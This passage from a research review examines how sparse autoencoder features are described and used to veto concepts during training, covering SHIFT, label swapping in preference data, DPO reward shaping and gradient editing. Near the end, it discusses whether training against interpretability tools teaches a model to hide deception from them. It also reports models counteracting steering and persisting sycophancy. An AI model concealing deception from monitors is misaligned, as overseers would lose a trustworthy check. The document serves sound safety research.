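Other features mainly affect attention, the mechanism that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Liu and Deng used the model's weights to pick out features that should concentrate a token's attention on a few others. Setting these features to zero changed the attention pattern more than removing comparable features did, by a median factor of at least 43. A description of the texts that activate such a feature may be accurate without explaining what vetoing the feature would do.

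### Do SAEs with better descriptions give better control?

A developer might hope to avoid these problems by choosing an SAE whose features are easy to describe. Wang, Hu and colleagues tested this idea in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), using 90 SAEs that covered three language models, five SAE designs and six sparsity levels. They scored each SAE's interpretability by the average detection score of its descriptions, and its steering by whether the steered text contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

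They then compared the SAEs two at a time and asked whether the one with the higher interpretability score also steered better. Kendall's τ summarises the answers:

τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

A τ of 1 would mean the two rankings agree perfectly, and 0 would mean they are unrelated. The version they used, τ_b, also corrects for ties. Across all 4,005 pairs, τ was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs. That is better than chance, but far too weak for interpretability to replace testing how well an SAE steers.

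The relation also varied with the type of SAE and the model. It was strongest, at 0.54, among SAEs with about 50 active features per token, and slightly negative among those with 520 or more. It ranged across models from 0.22 for Gemma 2 2B to 0.46 for Qwen 2.5 3B. Several of these subgroups are small, and the negative values could easily be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues next selected the features that most changed how confidently the model predicted its next token. This selection at least doubled the average steering score in each of the three language models. Across SAEs, the size of the improvement was almost unrelated to interpretability (τ = −0.069). They conclude that for the most effective features, interpretability is irrelevant at best and may be harmful.

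That conclusion goes too far, because the second correlation concerns each SAE's percentage improvement, not how well it steered after the selection. An SAE that already steers well has less room to improve. If interpretable SAEs start slightly ahead, as the first result suggests, that alone would lower the second correlation. Both results also compare averages for whole SAEs, whereas a person using a veto screen judges individual features. The safest reading is that a developer needs to measure a feature's effect separately, however well its description scores.

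### Features that share a description

Even a description that covers both sides of a feature may not identify it, because several features can share the same description. McCann (2026) calls this descriptive collision in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*. McCann analysed 722 features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M that Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) had described by hand in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. These features had only 235 distinct descriptions. The most common, "plural nouns", applied to 101 features, and 82% of the features shared their description with at least one other.

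He measures how much a description narrows down the choice of feature with a formula from information theory:

I = log₂ N − Σₐ (nₐ / N) log₂ nₐ

N is the number of features, nₐ is the number that share description a, and the sum runs over all distinct descriptions. The first term is the information needed to pick out one feature from the whole set, which is 9.50 bits for 722 features. Each bit halves the number of candidates. The second term is the average uncertainty that remains after someone reads the description. If eight features share a description, the reader still needs three bits to tell them apart. In McCann's data this term is 2.85 bits, so a description supplies 6.65 of the 9.50 bits, or 70%.

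An uncertainty of 2.85 bits corresponds to 2^2.85, or about 7.2, candidate features. This is the geometric mean, taken over all features, of the number of features that share a description. The 129 features with a unique description add nothing to the uncertainty. The 101 "plural nouns" features each leave 6.66 bits unresolved and together account for about a third of the total. The ordinary average would be above 20, because a feature picked at random is quite likely to come from one of the large groups.

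The figure of seven is unlikely to hold for a typical veto screen. Marks and colleagues were looking for circuits, groups of features that jointly produce a behaviour, and one of their main examples was subject–verb agreement, which *RelP* (2025) defines as matching a verb's form to a singular or plural subject. Any search for the features behind this ability will find many related to plural nouns. Thirteen of the 15 most common descriptions in the data concern singular or plural forms, and they cover 307 features. Without those features, the same formula gives about 1.2 bits of remaining uncertainty, or 2.4 candidates. Removing the largest groups was bound to lower the figure, but the size of the drop suggests that most of the collision comes from one area of grammar.

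The data also combine two models and many layers. The "plural nouns" features come from 18 different places in these networks, while a screen based on a single SAE would show features from only one. Collisions still occur within a single place, though. In one, ten features share the description "she".

McCann's count has a small discrepancy too. He reports 470 features from Gemma and 277 from Pythia, and says he removed one duplicate. That should leave 746, not 722. The missing 24 are too few to change the overall picture, but they make the exact percentages less certain.

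People wrote these descriptions, using three words on average. McCann expects machine-written descriptions to repeat at least as often, but he did not measure them. They are often longer, which makes exact repeats less likely. However, he counted only exact repeats, so "plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (noun phrases) count as different descriptions even though many readers could not tell them apart. The rate for machine-written descriptions could be higher or lower than the rate he measured.

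Several features can share a description without causing a wrong veto if all of them should go. Someone who wants a classifier to ignore gender can veto all ten "she" features without knowing how they differ. The shared description becomes a problem when only some of the features should go. Suppose training would strengthen two features described as "discussion of self-harm", one active on advice to seek help and the other on encouragement of self-harm. Vetoing both would remove useful advice, accepting both would keep the encouragement, and a reviewer couldn't tell from the descriptions which one to veto.

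A short description can omit details that a reviewer needs. In their notes on features described as "plural nouns", Marks and colleagues wrote that one is active in algebra, another in several languages, and a third mainly on objects in prepositional phrases. They added "not sure if spurious" to the note on the third. That comment bears directly on whether to accept or veto the feature, but a reviewer shown only the short description would not see it.

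Detection scores don't expose this problem because they test one feature at a time, so "plural nouns" could score 0.95 for many different features. McCann proposes a test in which the scorer must separate texts that activate only the given feature from texts that activate only a similar one. With eight similar features and four pairs of texts for each, this would take about 32 times as much compute as a detection score, and he has not yet tried it. He also proposes an alternative that needs less compute, which is to divide the detection score by the number of features with the same description. That would lower the scores of the ten "she" features even when someone wants to remove all of them.

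### Concepts spread over several features

A person may also veto the right feature but leave much of the concept in place. SAEs often divide one concept among several features, which researchers call feature splitting. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) explains why this happens. A small SAE might learn separate features for circle, square, red, blue and green, so a red circle activates two of them. A larger SAE might instead learn a feature for each combination, such as "red circle", so that fewer features are active at once. There would then be no "red" feature, and someone who wanted to veto red would have to veto "red circle" and "red square" separately. Newer designs called Matryoshka SAEs train nested groups of features, which encourages some features to stay general.

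Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found splitting in a real SAE for Gemma 2 2B, where one feature was active on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that start with a capital "L". A careful reader could spot a split like this from the descriptions and veto both features, but the shortened list a person sees may contain only one. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that features pointing in similar directions to a target concept tend to steer towards it about equally well. Vetoing one could therefore leave others that produce much the same behaviour, although that experiment tested steering, not removal.

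Feature absorption, in which a mathematics feature doesn't activate on algebra, is harder to spot. Chanin and colleagues studied a feature that seems to represent "starts with S". It activates on most tokens that begin with S, but not on "short", where a separate feature for that word activates instead.

The researchers checked whether the "short" feature had taken over the information about spelling. They asked the model for the word's first letter and set features to zero one at a time. The "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the answer. When they removed only the part of its direction that represents "starts with S" and repeated the test, the effect disappeared. The "short" feature was therefore also representing "starts with S", which a description like "the word 'short'" would leave out.

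Removing the "starts with S" feature doesn't remove the model's knowledge of how "short" begins, because that knowledge is in the "short" feature. Removing that feature instead would also remove the word's meaning, along with some spelling information. Similarly, a person could veto a general feature for insults but miss particular insults that have features of their own.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in wider SAEs and in those with fewer active features per token, and no setting eliminated it. They also proved that absorption lowers the training penalty when one concept always implies another. Their language-model experiments covered only first letters, where the right answer is always known, so the rate for concepts like insults or flattery is uncertain. Their measure is also conservative,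 because it counts only cases in which the general feature doesn't activate at all and a single other feature clearly dominates.

Merging related features into clusters, as Bhalla and colleagues do, should help with many split features. Absorption could defeat this approach if the software groups features by whether they are active on the same tokens. The "starts with S" feature is inactive on the tokens where the "short" feature is active, so the two would look unrelated. Comparing the directions that features add to the activations might catch more of these pairs, but the overlap can be small. The direction for "short" had a similarity of only 0.12 to the direction for "starts with S", on a scale where 1 means identical. The "short" feature made up for this by activating about five times as strongly as the general feature usually does.

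Part of a concept may not be in any feature, because an SAE does not reproduce a model's activations perfectly. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, replaced the activations of three language models with their SAE reconstructions and measured how much the models' predictions changed. In Llama 3 8B, reconstructions of the later layers preserved the predictions better than those of the early and middle layers. The experiment tested whole SAEs, so it does not show which concepts are lost. Still, vetoing every feature with a relevant description would not affect whatever the SAE had failed to capture.

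### How the errors could add up

The following numbers are an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose a person reviews 200 features, of which 20 are harmful. Suppose also that 62% of the descriptions are adequate, the share that passed Parkhamchuk and Payne's check by hand, and that the person follows every description perfectly. A bad description always makes a harmful feature sound harmless, and it makes 5% of harmless features sound harmful. The expected number of errors of each kind is then:

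harmful features accepted = 20 × 0.38 = 7.6

harmless features vetoed = 180 × 0.38 × 0.05 ≈ 3.4

| | Vetoed | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful features (20) | 12.4 | 7.6 |
| Harmless features (180) | 3.4 | 176.6 |

The review is still worthwhile under these assumptions, because it reduces the harmful share from 10% of all features to about 4% of the accepted ones. But the person still accepts more than a third of the harmful features, and more than one in five vetoes removes a harmless one. Reading more carefully would not reduce either error rate, because the person already follows the descriptions perfectly.

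The assumption that a bad description always hides a harmful feature is probably too pessimistic. Some of the faulty descriptions in the hand check were only unclear or long-winded, and a reader might still notice that the feature was harmful. If bad descriptions hid harmful features only half the time, readers would let through 3.8 harmful features instead of 7.6 and would still veto 3.4 harmless ones.

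Other assumptions in the calculation are optimistic. Real readers also make mistakes. Crowd workers, for example, have kept features that mix two concepts, as a later section describes. Harmful features may also have worse descriptions than average, particularly if they depend on long context. The calculation counts each of the 12.4 correct vetoes as a complete success, even if the same harmful concept remains in a neighbouring feature that the person accepted or never saw.

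## How an accepted or vetoed feature changes training

A veto has no effect until software turns it into a change to the model, its training data or its reward. The idea of letting a person veto individual features goes back to SHIFT, a method that *Sparse Feature Circuits* introduced in 2024. SHIFT edits a trained classifier, a model that sorts texts into categories. It is meant to fix classifiers whose training data contain an irrelevant signal that predicts the labels perfectly.

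### Removing features from a finished classifier

Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to read short biographies and decide whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Every professor in the training set was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could get every answer right from gender alone. Most methods for removing a spurious feature need examples in which the two signals come apart, such as female professors. SHIFT doesn't, because a person supplies the missing information by judging which features are irrelevant. It has four steps:

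1. Software finds the features that the classifier uses.
2. A person inspects each feature and judges whether it is relevant to the task.
3. The software ablates the irrelevant features by setting them to zero.
4. Optionally, the developer trains the edited classifier further on the same data.

To find the features, the software estimates how much the classifier's error would change without each one:

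effect of feature a = m(x with a set to 0) − m(x)

Here m(x) is the classifier's error on biography x, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label. A large positive effect means the classifier does worse without the feature. Rerunning the model for every feature would take too long, so the researchers estimated the effects from gradients, which measure how the error responds to small changes in each feature. For a classifier built on Pythia-70M, this left the researchers 67 features to judge, and they vetoed 55.

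They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. In the table, gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50% means gender no longer affects the answer. The last column gives the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group |
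|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After the researchers' 55 vetoes | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After the vetoes and further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| After ablating the 55 features that contributed most to gender accuracy | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

After further training, the edited classifier matched one trained on balanced data. The fourth row shows results for features chosen by software with access to the gender labels. The features the researchers chose did equally well on profession and clearly better for the worst group. The researchers also tried the method on neurons, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. That counts against Cammarata's view that neurons can be interpreted without an SAE, at least in this small model.

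However, the researchers judged the features themselves and did not rely on automatic descriptions. They assessed each feature's inputs by reading the texts that activated it most strongly, and its effects by looking at the tokens whose probabilities changed most when they ablated it. They had also built the dataset around gender, so they knew what kind of irrelevant feature to expect, although the method doesn't require this. The experiment shows that vetoes can work very well when experts choose them from good evidence. The next section describes experiments in which non-experts disabled features.

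The task was also unusually clear-cut. A feature that promotes "she" should not affect the decision about whether someone is a nurse, but few features are irrelevant to everything a general assistant does.

### Replacing the person with a language model

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) automated SHIFT to compare SAEs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced the researchers and rated from 0 to 4 how closely each feature related to each concept, such as gender or a profession. It based each rating on five texts that strongly activate the feature and the five tokens that the feature promotes most.

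The researchers labelled 60 examples by hand and reworded the prompt after looking at the disagreements. They report the resulting agreement as Cohen's kappa, which was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. Kappa corrects for the agreement that two judges would reach by luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases in which the judges agree, and pₑ is the share in which they would agree by chance, given how often each judge gives each answer. A kappa of 0 means the judges agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree.

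The correction matters because most features have nothing to do with gender. Suppose a person and a model each call 20% of features gender-related. By chance, they would agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68% of features. With a kappa of 0.44, they would agree on 82%, but the model would still miss about 45% of the features that the person calls gender-related.

Karvonen and colleagues regarded agreement above 0.4 as reasonable. It could well be lower on new features, because they had adjusted the prompt to fix disagreements on their own examples. Claude also tended to give a score of 0 to features that were related to a concept, so the researchers counted any score of 1 or more as a relation. If Claude fails to link a feature to nursing, for example, the software ablates a feature that the classifier needs.

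To compare SAEs, they converted accuracy into a score:

score = (accuracy after ablation − original accuracy) / (best possible accuracy − original accuracy)

The best possible accuracy is that of a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. By this formula, the 55 vetoes in the biography experiment score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86. Across SAEs, scores with Claude's judgements correlated at 0.81 with scores without them, so leaving Claude out changed the comparison only moderately.

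The following year, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) left the judge out of *SAEBench*, a widely used set of SAE tests, citing the judge's cost and potential biases. Their version of the test, called spurious correlation removal, trains a separate classifier to predict the unwanted signal and ablates the features that contribute most to its predictions. They report that features selected this way matched the intended concepts when people and a language model checked them.

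That is a sensible way to compare SAEs, but it requires labels for the unwanted signal, which SHIFT was designed to do without. It also leaves the accept-or-veto decision out of the test. A good score shows that vetoing an SAE's features would work if somebody picked the right ones, but it is not evidence that anyone would.

A developer who picks a larger SAE for its better descriptions could end up with weaker vetoes. In *SAEBench*, as the number of features grew from about 4,000 to 65,000, automatic interpretability scores generally rose, but most SAE designs became worse at removing an unwanted signal with a fixed number of ablations. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that feature splitting is the cause, and the Matryoshka design, which is meant to limit splitting, generally improved with size.

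The evidence for this trade-off is weaker than it looks. Chanin (2026) audited the test in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and concluded that nobody should use it to evaluate SAEs. When the test ablated ten features, the scores of two out of four SAEs fell as their training progressed, as if training made them worse. When it ablated many features on artificial data with known features, its scores were negatively correlated with the SAEs' true quality.

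Chanin also ran the test five times on a standard SAE for Gemma 2 2B. Ablating ten features gave an average score of 0.17, and ablating 500 gave 0.35. Both are far below the 0.86 from the biography experiment. The test's flaws may explain part of the gap, and so may the use of a single SAE at one layer, whereas Marks and colleagues used SAEs throughout a much smaller model. Still, vetoes probably won't be as effective with every SAE as they were in the original experiment.

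### Changing the labels

Ablating a feature makes sense for a classifier with one narrow task. An assistant may need the same feature for other tasks, so it is often better to leave the feature in place and change what the model learns to do with it. The most direct way to do this is to edit the training data.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) looked for features in preference datasets without examining the activations of the model they intended to train. They computed an embedding of each response with an existing system, subtracted the rejected or competing response's embedding from the other's, and trained an SAE on the differences. Each dataset's SAE had only 32 features, which a person can read through in a few minutes, and about four were active for a typical pair.

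GPT-5 wrote each description from five response pairs in which the feature was strong. A smaller model then used the description to judge which response in each of 300 other pairs showed the described concept more. The researchers kept a description only if these judgements correlated significantly with the feature. They then estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of being preferred, after accounting for length.

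In data from LMArena, a website where users compare answers from different models, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. The researchers read the pairs with the strongest values for this feature and found that one response typically correctly refused a toxic request, while the other often complied. Users overwhelmingly chose the less safe answer, so a model trained on their votes would learn to comply with toxic requests.

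Movva and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected responses in up to 1,000 of these pairs instead of deleting them, starting with the pairs in which the feature was strongest. They then trained a reward model, which scores responses and can guide the training of an assistant. On the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models, accuracy rose from 8.9% to 46.2%; guessing would get 25%. Scores on other subjects, including mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the original model's margin of error.

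That is a large gain for so few changed labels, though a reward model with 46.2% accuracy still gets most of the safety questions wrong. The researchers did not train an assistant with the reward model. As with SHIFT, they chose the feature themselves after reading examples.

Swapping labels is a stronger intervention than deleting pairs because it trains the model toward the opposite preference instead of only removing examples of the original one. A mistaken swap therefore does more harm than a mistaken deletion. The refusal feature occurs in 16% of the LMArena data, and swapping every such pair might have taught the model to refuse harmless requests. Starting with the strongest examples probably reduced that risk.

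Another dataset, Community Alignment, shows how easily someone could misread an accurate description. Responses that emphasised sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, and the examples suggest this was because sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked. A reader might instead conclude that the annotators disliked environmentalism, and veto the feature as a political bias or accept it as an honest preference, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The model should learn to stay on topic without learning to avoid sustainability when it is relevant. Neither accepting nor vetoing the feature would teach it that, so someone would need to add examples in which sustainability is relevant.

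Movva and colleagues say that descriptions are only a starting point and recommend reading examples across a feature's whole range. Three outside machine-learning researchers reviewed 47 preference-related features and found all of them interpretable and 41 helpful. However, in predicting preferences, the features achieved only 67% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. A model trained on the data could therefore learn preferences that are not on the list, and no veto would affect them.

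### Four ways to apply a veto during training

Bhalla and colleagues compared more ways of applying a veto, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Their starting point is a standard result about what training with a reward does to the probability of each response:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

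The number β controls how far training can move the model from where it started. If the reward is a sum of scores for separate concepts, such as helpfulness, bold type and flattery, then a veto should cancel one of those scores, so that the model gains nothing from the concept. The researchers call this "explaining away" the concept, and they tested four ways of doing it:

- Data filtering removes the examples, or individual tokens, in which the unwanted concept accounts for the preference.
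- Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour. The behaviour is then a response to the instruction, so the model has less to gain from adopting it in general. After training, the developer leaves the instruction out.
- Activation steering pushes the model's activations towards the concept during training. Because the push already produces the behaviour, training has less reason to build it into the model, and the developer removes the push afterwards.
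- Reward shaping subtracts a penalty from the reward. The new reward is r − λs, where s measures how strongly a response shows the concept and λ sets the size of the penalty.

A developer who wants more of a concept can reverse the sign of the penalty or the push. Accepting a feature can therefore mean either leaving the training unchanged or reinforcing the concept.

Before testing vetoes, the researchers checked whether their list of features predicted what training would change. They compared the changes implied by the Dolci data with how the model's responses actually changed after DPO. For concepts across the whole dataset, the predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in the measured changes (R² = 0.9). For concepts in response to particular kinds of prompt, they accounted for 58%, which is unsurprising because many of those prompt groups made up only about 0.1% of the data. This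 is probably the best evidence that such a screen shows a person real consequences of training.

The researchers first tested the four methods on traits they had planted. They rewrote 5% of the training examples to teach a model one of five traits, such as overconfidence, formality or mentioning goblins. The model trained on the goblin data mentioned goblins in half of its answers to one set of test prompts. All four methods could reduce the planted traits, but filtering tokens worked less well for traits such as cheerfulness, which don't depend on particular words. The researchers already knew which trait to remove and had generated matching examples to find its direction, so the test measured how well vetoes work but not how well people choose them.

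### Side effects and stubborn behaviours

Real training data was harder to handle. DPO on Dolci made the model use more bold type, dashes, emoji, tables and horizontal lines. Bhalla and colleagues vetoed one of these features at a time and checked the model's answers for all five. Filtering tokens and shaping the reward were the most effective at returning formatting to its earlier level, usually with little loss of accuracy on general tests. Vetoing one feature often reduced the others, perhaps because a classifier trained to detect bold type actually detects any heavily formatted text.

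Vetoes that used SAE features had fewer side effects, but they also reduced the target habit less. Feature splitting could explain both results. If an SAE has one feature for bold type in web formatting and another for bold type in scientific documents, vetoing the first doesn't affect tables but misses bold type in scientific documents. A person who vetoes "bold text" therefore has to choose between removing too little and too much, but can't tell this from the description.

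Safety behaviour was a harder test. DPO on Dolci had made models more willing to comply with harmful requests. The researchers tried to reverse this in four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, without making the models refuse harmless requests. Only reward shaping did this fairly consistently, and increasing λ produced more refusals of harmful requests. Filtering can only remove what the model would learn from the data, whereas a large enough penalty or bonus can push the model further than the data would. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement, so the researchers dropped it from this experiment.

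Strengthening a trait can also reduce a model's general performance. When the researchers used reward shaping to make a model more playful, playfulness rose steadily with λ, but scores on general tests fell roughly in proportion.

The four behaviours tied to particular kinds of prompt were the most resistant, and the questionable fan fiction shows one reason why. The researchers filtered out examples of it, yet DPO still made the model somewhat more inclined to write it. They traced this to an earlier stage of training, whose data contained a much larger cluster of such stories. Filtering the DPO data did not remove what the model had already learned from them, so any later examples that encouraged fan fiction in general could strengthen the questionable kind too.

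The other case is flattery in answers about physics. Before DPO began, the model already scored high on general tests of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Increasing the penalty brought sycophancy back to roughly that level but no lower, and large penalties reduced general accuracy. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that a veto has a limited effect when the data contain few clear examples of the concept. Someone who vetoes "flattery" would probably expect a model that doesn't flatter, but at best they would get one that flatters about as much as it did before DPO.

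### Choosing what to learn from each example

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes applying the accept-or-veto choice at every step of training. Its example is a text that works through basic arithmetic in the style of a pirate. Training on many such texts would make a model better at arithmetic but also make it talk like a pirate all the time, and a developer might want only the improvement in arithmetic.

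For each training example, the model computes a gradient, which specifies how to change its internal numbers to fit that example better. Goodfire splits the gradient into contributions from SAE features:

contribution of feature i = average over tokens of aᵢ × (vᵢ · g)

Here aᵢ is how strongly the feature is active on a token, vᵢ is the feature's direction, and g is the gradient of the model's activations at that token. The product vᵢ · g is large when the update points along the feature's direction. In the pirate example, the resulting list includes pirate speech and arithmetic, as well as two features nobody would have thought to ask for, "encouraging and positive language" and sentences that begin with "So".

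A user could then write that they want the model to stop talking like a pirate. Software would find the pirate features by their automatic descriptions and exclude their contributions from the update. Goodfire also suggests that a language model with a written set of principles could make these choices for every example. Nobody would need to read the list, so the accuracy of the descriptions would matter even more. The software could act on a wrong description, such as "coding" for the Dart feature, thousands of times before anyone had a reason to check it.

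The obvious way to exclude a feature is to remove its direction from the gradient, by subtracting the part of the gradient that points along it:

g′ = g − (g · v)v

Goodfire warns that vetoing a feature eventually fails, and a toy example shows why. Suppose a model's tendency to talk like a pirate is p = a + 0.1b, and training can change both a and b. The developer vetoes a, but the data still reward pirate speech, so training continues to increase b. Changing b has a tenth of the effect of changing a, and its gradient is a tenth as large, so the model learns pirate speech about a hundred times more slowly, but still learns it with enough training.

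Real models have many routes like b, such as neighbouring features and activity the SAE fails to reconstruct. The vetoed feature would stay inactive throughout, so someone who checked only that feature would conclude that the veto had worked.

The biography experiment seems to contradict this, because further training on data that still rewarded the use of gender made the classifier rely on gender slightly less. Gender accuracy fell from 54.0% to 52.0%. This is probably because a simple classifier has few ways to rebuild a concept after losing the features that carried it. A whole language model has far more ways to do so during training.

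Bhalla and colleagues found something similar when they used steering during training to strengthen refusals. They steered activations on the preferred responses, some of which complied with harmful requests. Afterwards, the steering direction had less effect on the model's refusals, and recomputing it from the trained model recovered only part of the effect. They suggest that the model had learned to counteract the steering because the data rewarded the opposite behaviour. Steering on the rejected responses, so that the steering accounted for the refusals the data were teaching the model to avoid, worked better and left the direction more usable.

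Goodfire concludes that, in general, a method should not work against what a model learns from the data. It says that algorithms exist that let a developer teach a model the arithmetic without the pirate speech, but the essay doesn't describe one in enough detail to judge it.

### Does this kind of training ruin the tools?

The detour around a veto illustrates a broader objection to using interpretability in training. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who put the objection this way in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." If training penalises a model whenever a tool detects deception, the model may become less deceptive, or its deception may become harder for the tool to detect, because either change lowers the penalty. Some safety researchers call training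 against an interpretability tool in this way "the most forbidden technique".

The objection extends beyond a single failed veto because developers also hope to use interpretability as an independent check on a finished model, and a tool that has shaped the training can no longer serve as one. In a reply to the post *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, a critic argued for this reason that safety work needs these tools as a test set kept out of training.

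Goodfire's answer rests partly on its work on hallucinations, or invented facts, in which a probe (a small classifier that reads a model's activations) supplied the reward. The probe read a frozen copy of the model, so the model being trained could not escape detection by changing its own activations. According to Goodfire, the method kept reducing hallucinations over billions of tokens of training, and the probe could still detect them in the trained model. This is a good reason to reject the claim that using a probe as a reward always ruins the probe. It is much weaker evidence about deception, because a model that invents a date has no particular reason to hide it.

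The other part of the answer is to use different tools for training and testing. Training needs tools that take little compute, such as SAEs, while a test before release can use slow, thorough ones, such as AI agents that investigate a model at length. Goodfire acknowledges that this is still hypothetical and that the tools may share assumptions about how models represent concepts. If they do, they may miss the same concepts. Goodfire also says any such solution would need extensive testing before anyone used it to train a leading model.

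*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* leaves open whether using these methods on leading models would do more good than harm, but argues that skipping the research that could settle the question would be a mistake. That seems right, and much of the disagreement is about when to deploy such methods, not whether to study them.

The objection also applies to some vetoes much more than others. Movva and colleagues found their features in the output of a separate embedding system and changed the labels before training started. The trained model's activations played no part in choosing or enforcing the veto, so training created no direct incentive to hide anything from an SAE. Penalties or gradient edits based on the model's current activations create that incentive at every step. A developer who wants to keep interpretability as an independent check therefore has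 a reason to prefer changing the data where that works well enough.

### Noticing and undoing a mistaken veto

People will sometimes veto a useful feature, and the methods differ considerably in how easily a developer can find the mistake and undo it.

| Method | What a reviewer can inspect | How to undo a veto |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation in a finished model | The same input with the feature on and off | Stop setting the feature to zero |
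| Ablation with further training | The edited model before and after training | Restore the feature and the earlier model, then retrain |
| Filtering or swapping labels | Every example that changed | Restore the examples and retrain |
| Inoculation prompting | The wording of the added instruction | Remove the instruction and retrain |
| Reward shaping | The score and penalty for each response | Set the penalty to zero and retrain |
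| Steering or editing gradients | A direction in the activations, with its description | Remove the edit and retrain |

Ablation without further training is the easiest method to reverse, because a developer can switch the feature back on and compare the answers immediately. The other methods require a new training run from an earlier copy of the model, because the mistaken veto has affected everything the model learned afterwards. If a run included several vetoes, it may also be hard to tell which one caused a problem without repeating the training with each veto removed in turn.

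Changes to the data are slower to undo than gradient edits but easier to inspect. If someone vetoes "refuses user's request", a colleague who knows nothing about SAEs can look through the swapped pairs before training begins and notice that some of the refusals were unjustified. With a gradient edit, the reviewer sees only a direction and its description, and can't tell from these whether the description is wrong.

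Ordinary accuracy tests can miss even a reversible mistake. Marks and colleagues could tell that their vetoes had worked because they had a balanced test set that included male nurses and female professors. SHIFT is meant for cases where no such data exist. On the original data, a classifier that had lost its profession features and kept its gender features would still score very well, because gender and profession were perfectly correlated there.

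General tests of an assistant can miss similar problems. Scores for mathematics and general knowledge would probably not change if a mistaken veto removed the model's tendency to advise people in distress to seek help. To catch that, a developer would have to train models with and without the veto and compare their answers to the kinds of prompt that used to activate the feature. The feature's activating examples are a natural source of these prompts, and comparing the answers requires no knowledge of SAEs.

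## What happened when crowd workers and practitioners chose features

Experts corrected Marks and colleagues' profession classifier by vetoing 55 features. Crowd workers had done a similar job four years earlier with much less information. In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) asked Mechanical Turk workers to judge the features of text classifiers, then used the answers to switch some features off. This is still the closest precedent for a veto by lay people.

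### Word clouds and a majority vote

The classifiers were small convolutional networks that scanned texts for phrases of two, three or four words. Each network learned 30 features, and a final layer combined them into a probability for each category. For every feature, software collected the phrases in the training texts that activated it and drew them as a word cloud, with larger type for phrases that activated it more strongly. One cloud from a sentiment classifier contains "love love", "love my" and "loves his".

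Ten workers looked at each cloud and chose the category it suggested, or answered that it could be either. The software compared the majority's answer with the category that the network's own weights linked to the feature. If the two differed, it disabled the feature by means of a mask:

p = softmax((W ⊙ Q)f + b)

Here f holds the 30 feature values for a text, W holds the weight of each feature for each category, and b holds offsets. Softmax turns the totals into probabilities p. The mask Q has the same shape as W and starts as all ones, and ⊙ multiplies the two entry by entry. Setting a feature's column in Q to zero removes that feature from every category's total. The researchers then retrained the final layer on the original data, with the mask in place and the rest of the network frozen.

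The workers matched phrases to categories, and the software derived the vetoes from their answers, so the workers never had to consider what a model should learn.

In a preliminary experiment, the researchers tested whether such answers contain useful information. They trained classifiers on only 500 restaurant reviews, so that some features would be poor, and had workers rate how clearly each cloud conveyed positive or negative sentiment. They measured performance with macro F1. For each category, F1 combines the share of the classifier's answers for that category that are right with the share of the category's texts it finds, and macro F1 is the average across categories. Disabling the ten best-rated features lowered macro F1 from 0.732 to 0.676, while disabling the ten worst-rated raised it slightly, to 0.743. On product reviews with four categories, disabling the ten worst-rated features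 lowered macro F1 from 0.829 to 0.821, and disabling the ten best-rated lowered it to 0.744.

The ratings were less useful for another kind of network, which processes text word by word in both directions. On the restaurant reviews, disabling its ten middle-rated features hurt performance more than disabling its ten top-rated ones. The researchers suspect that their word clouds misrepresented what these features respond to. Workers answered much the same question for both networks, so the word clouds are the most likely cause.

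### When the vote increased bias

The main experiments concerned gender bias. One classifier labeled each biography as a surgeon's or a nurse's. Another labeled posts as abusive or not, and was trained on data known to make classifiers label harmless texts about women as abusive. The instructions firmly told workers not to treat gender words as evidence for either category.

To measure bias, the researchers compared the classifier's error rate on all texts with its error rates on texts that mention men or women:

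false-positive gap = |FPR − FPR(male)| + |FPR − FPR(female)|

FPR is the false-positive rate, here the share of surgeons the classifier labels as nurses, or of harmless posts it labels as abusive. The false-negative gap measures the difference between genders for the opposite error. A gap of zero means that the error rate doesn't differ by gender.

| Task and measure | Original | After the workers' vote | After one annotator's stricter rule |
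|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies: false-positive gap | 0.250 | 0.163 | 0.118 |
| Biographies: false-negative gap | 0.338 | 0.149 | 0.085 |
| Biographies: macro F1 | 0.950 | 0.934 | 0.933 |
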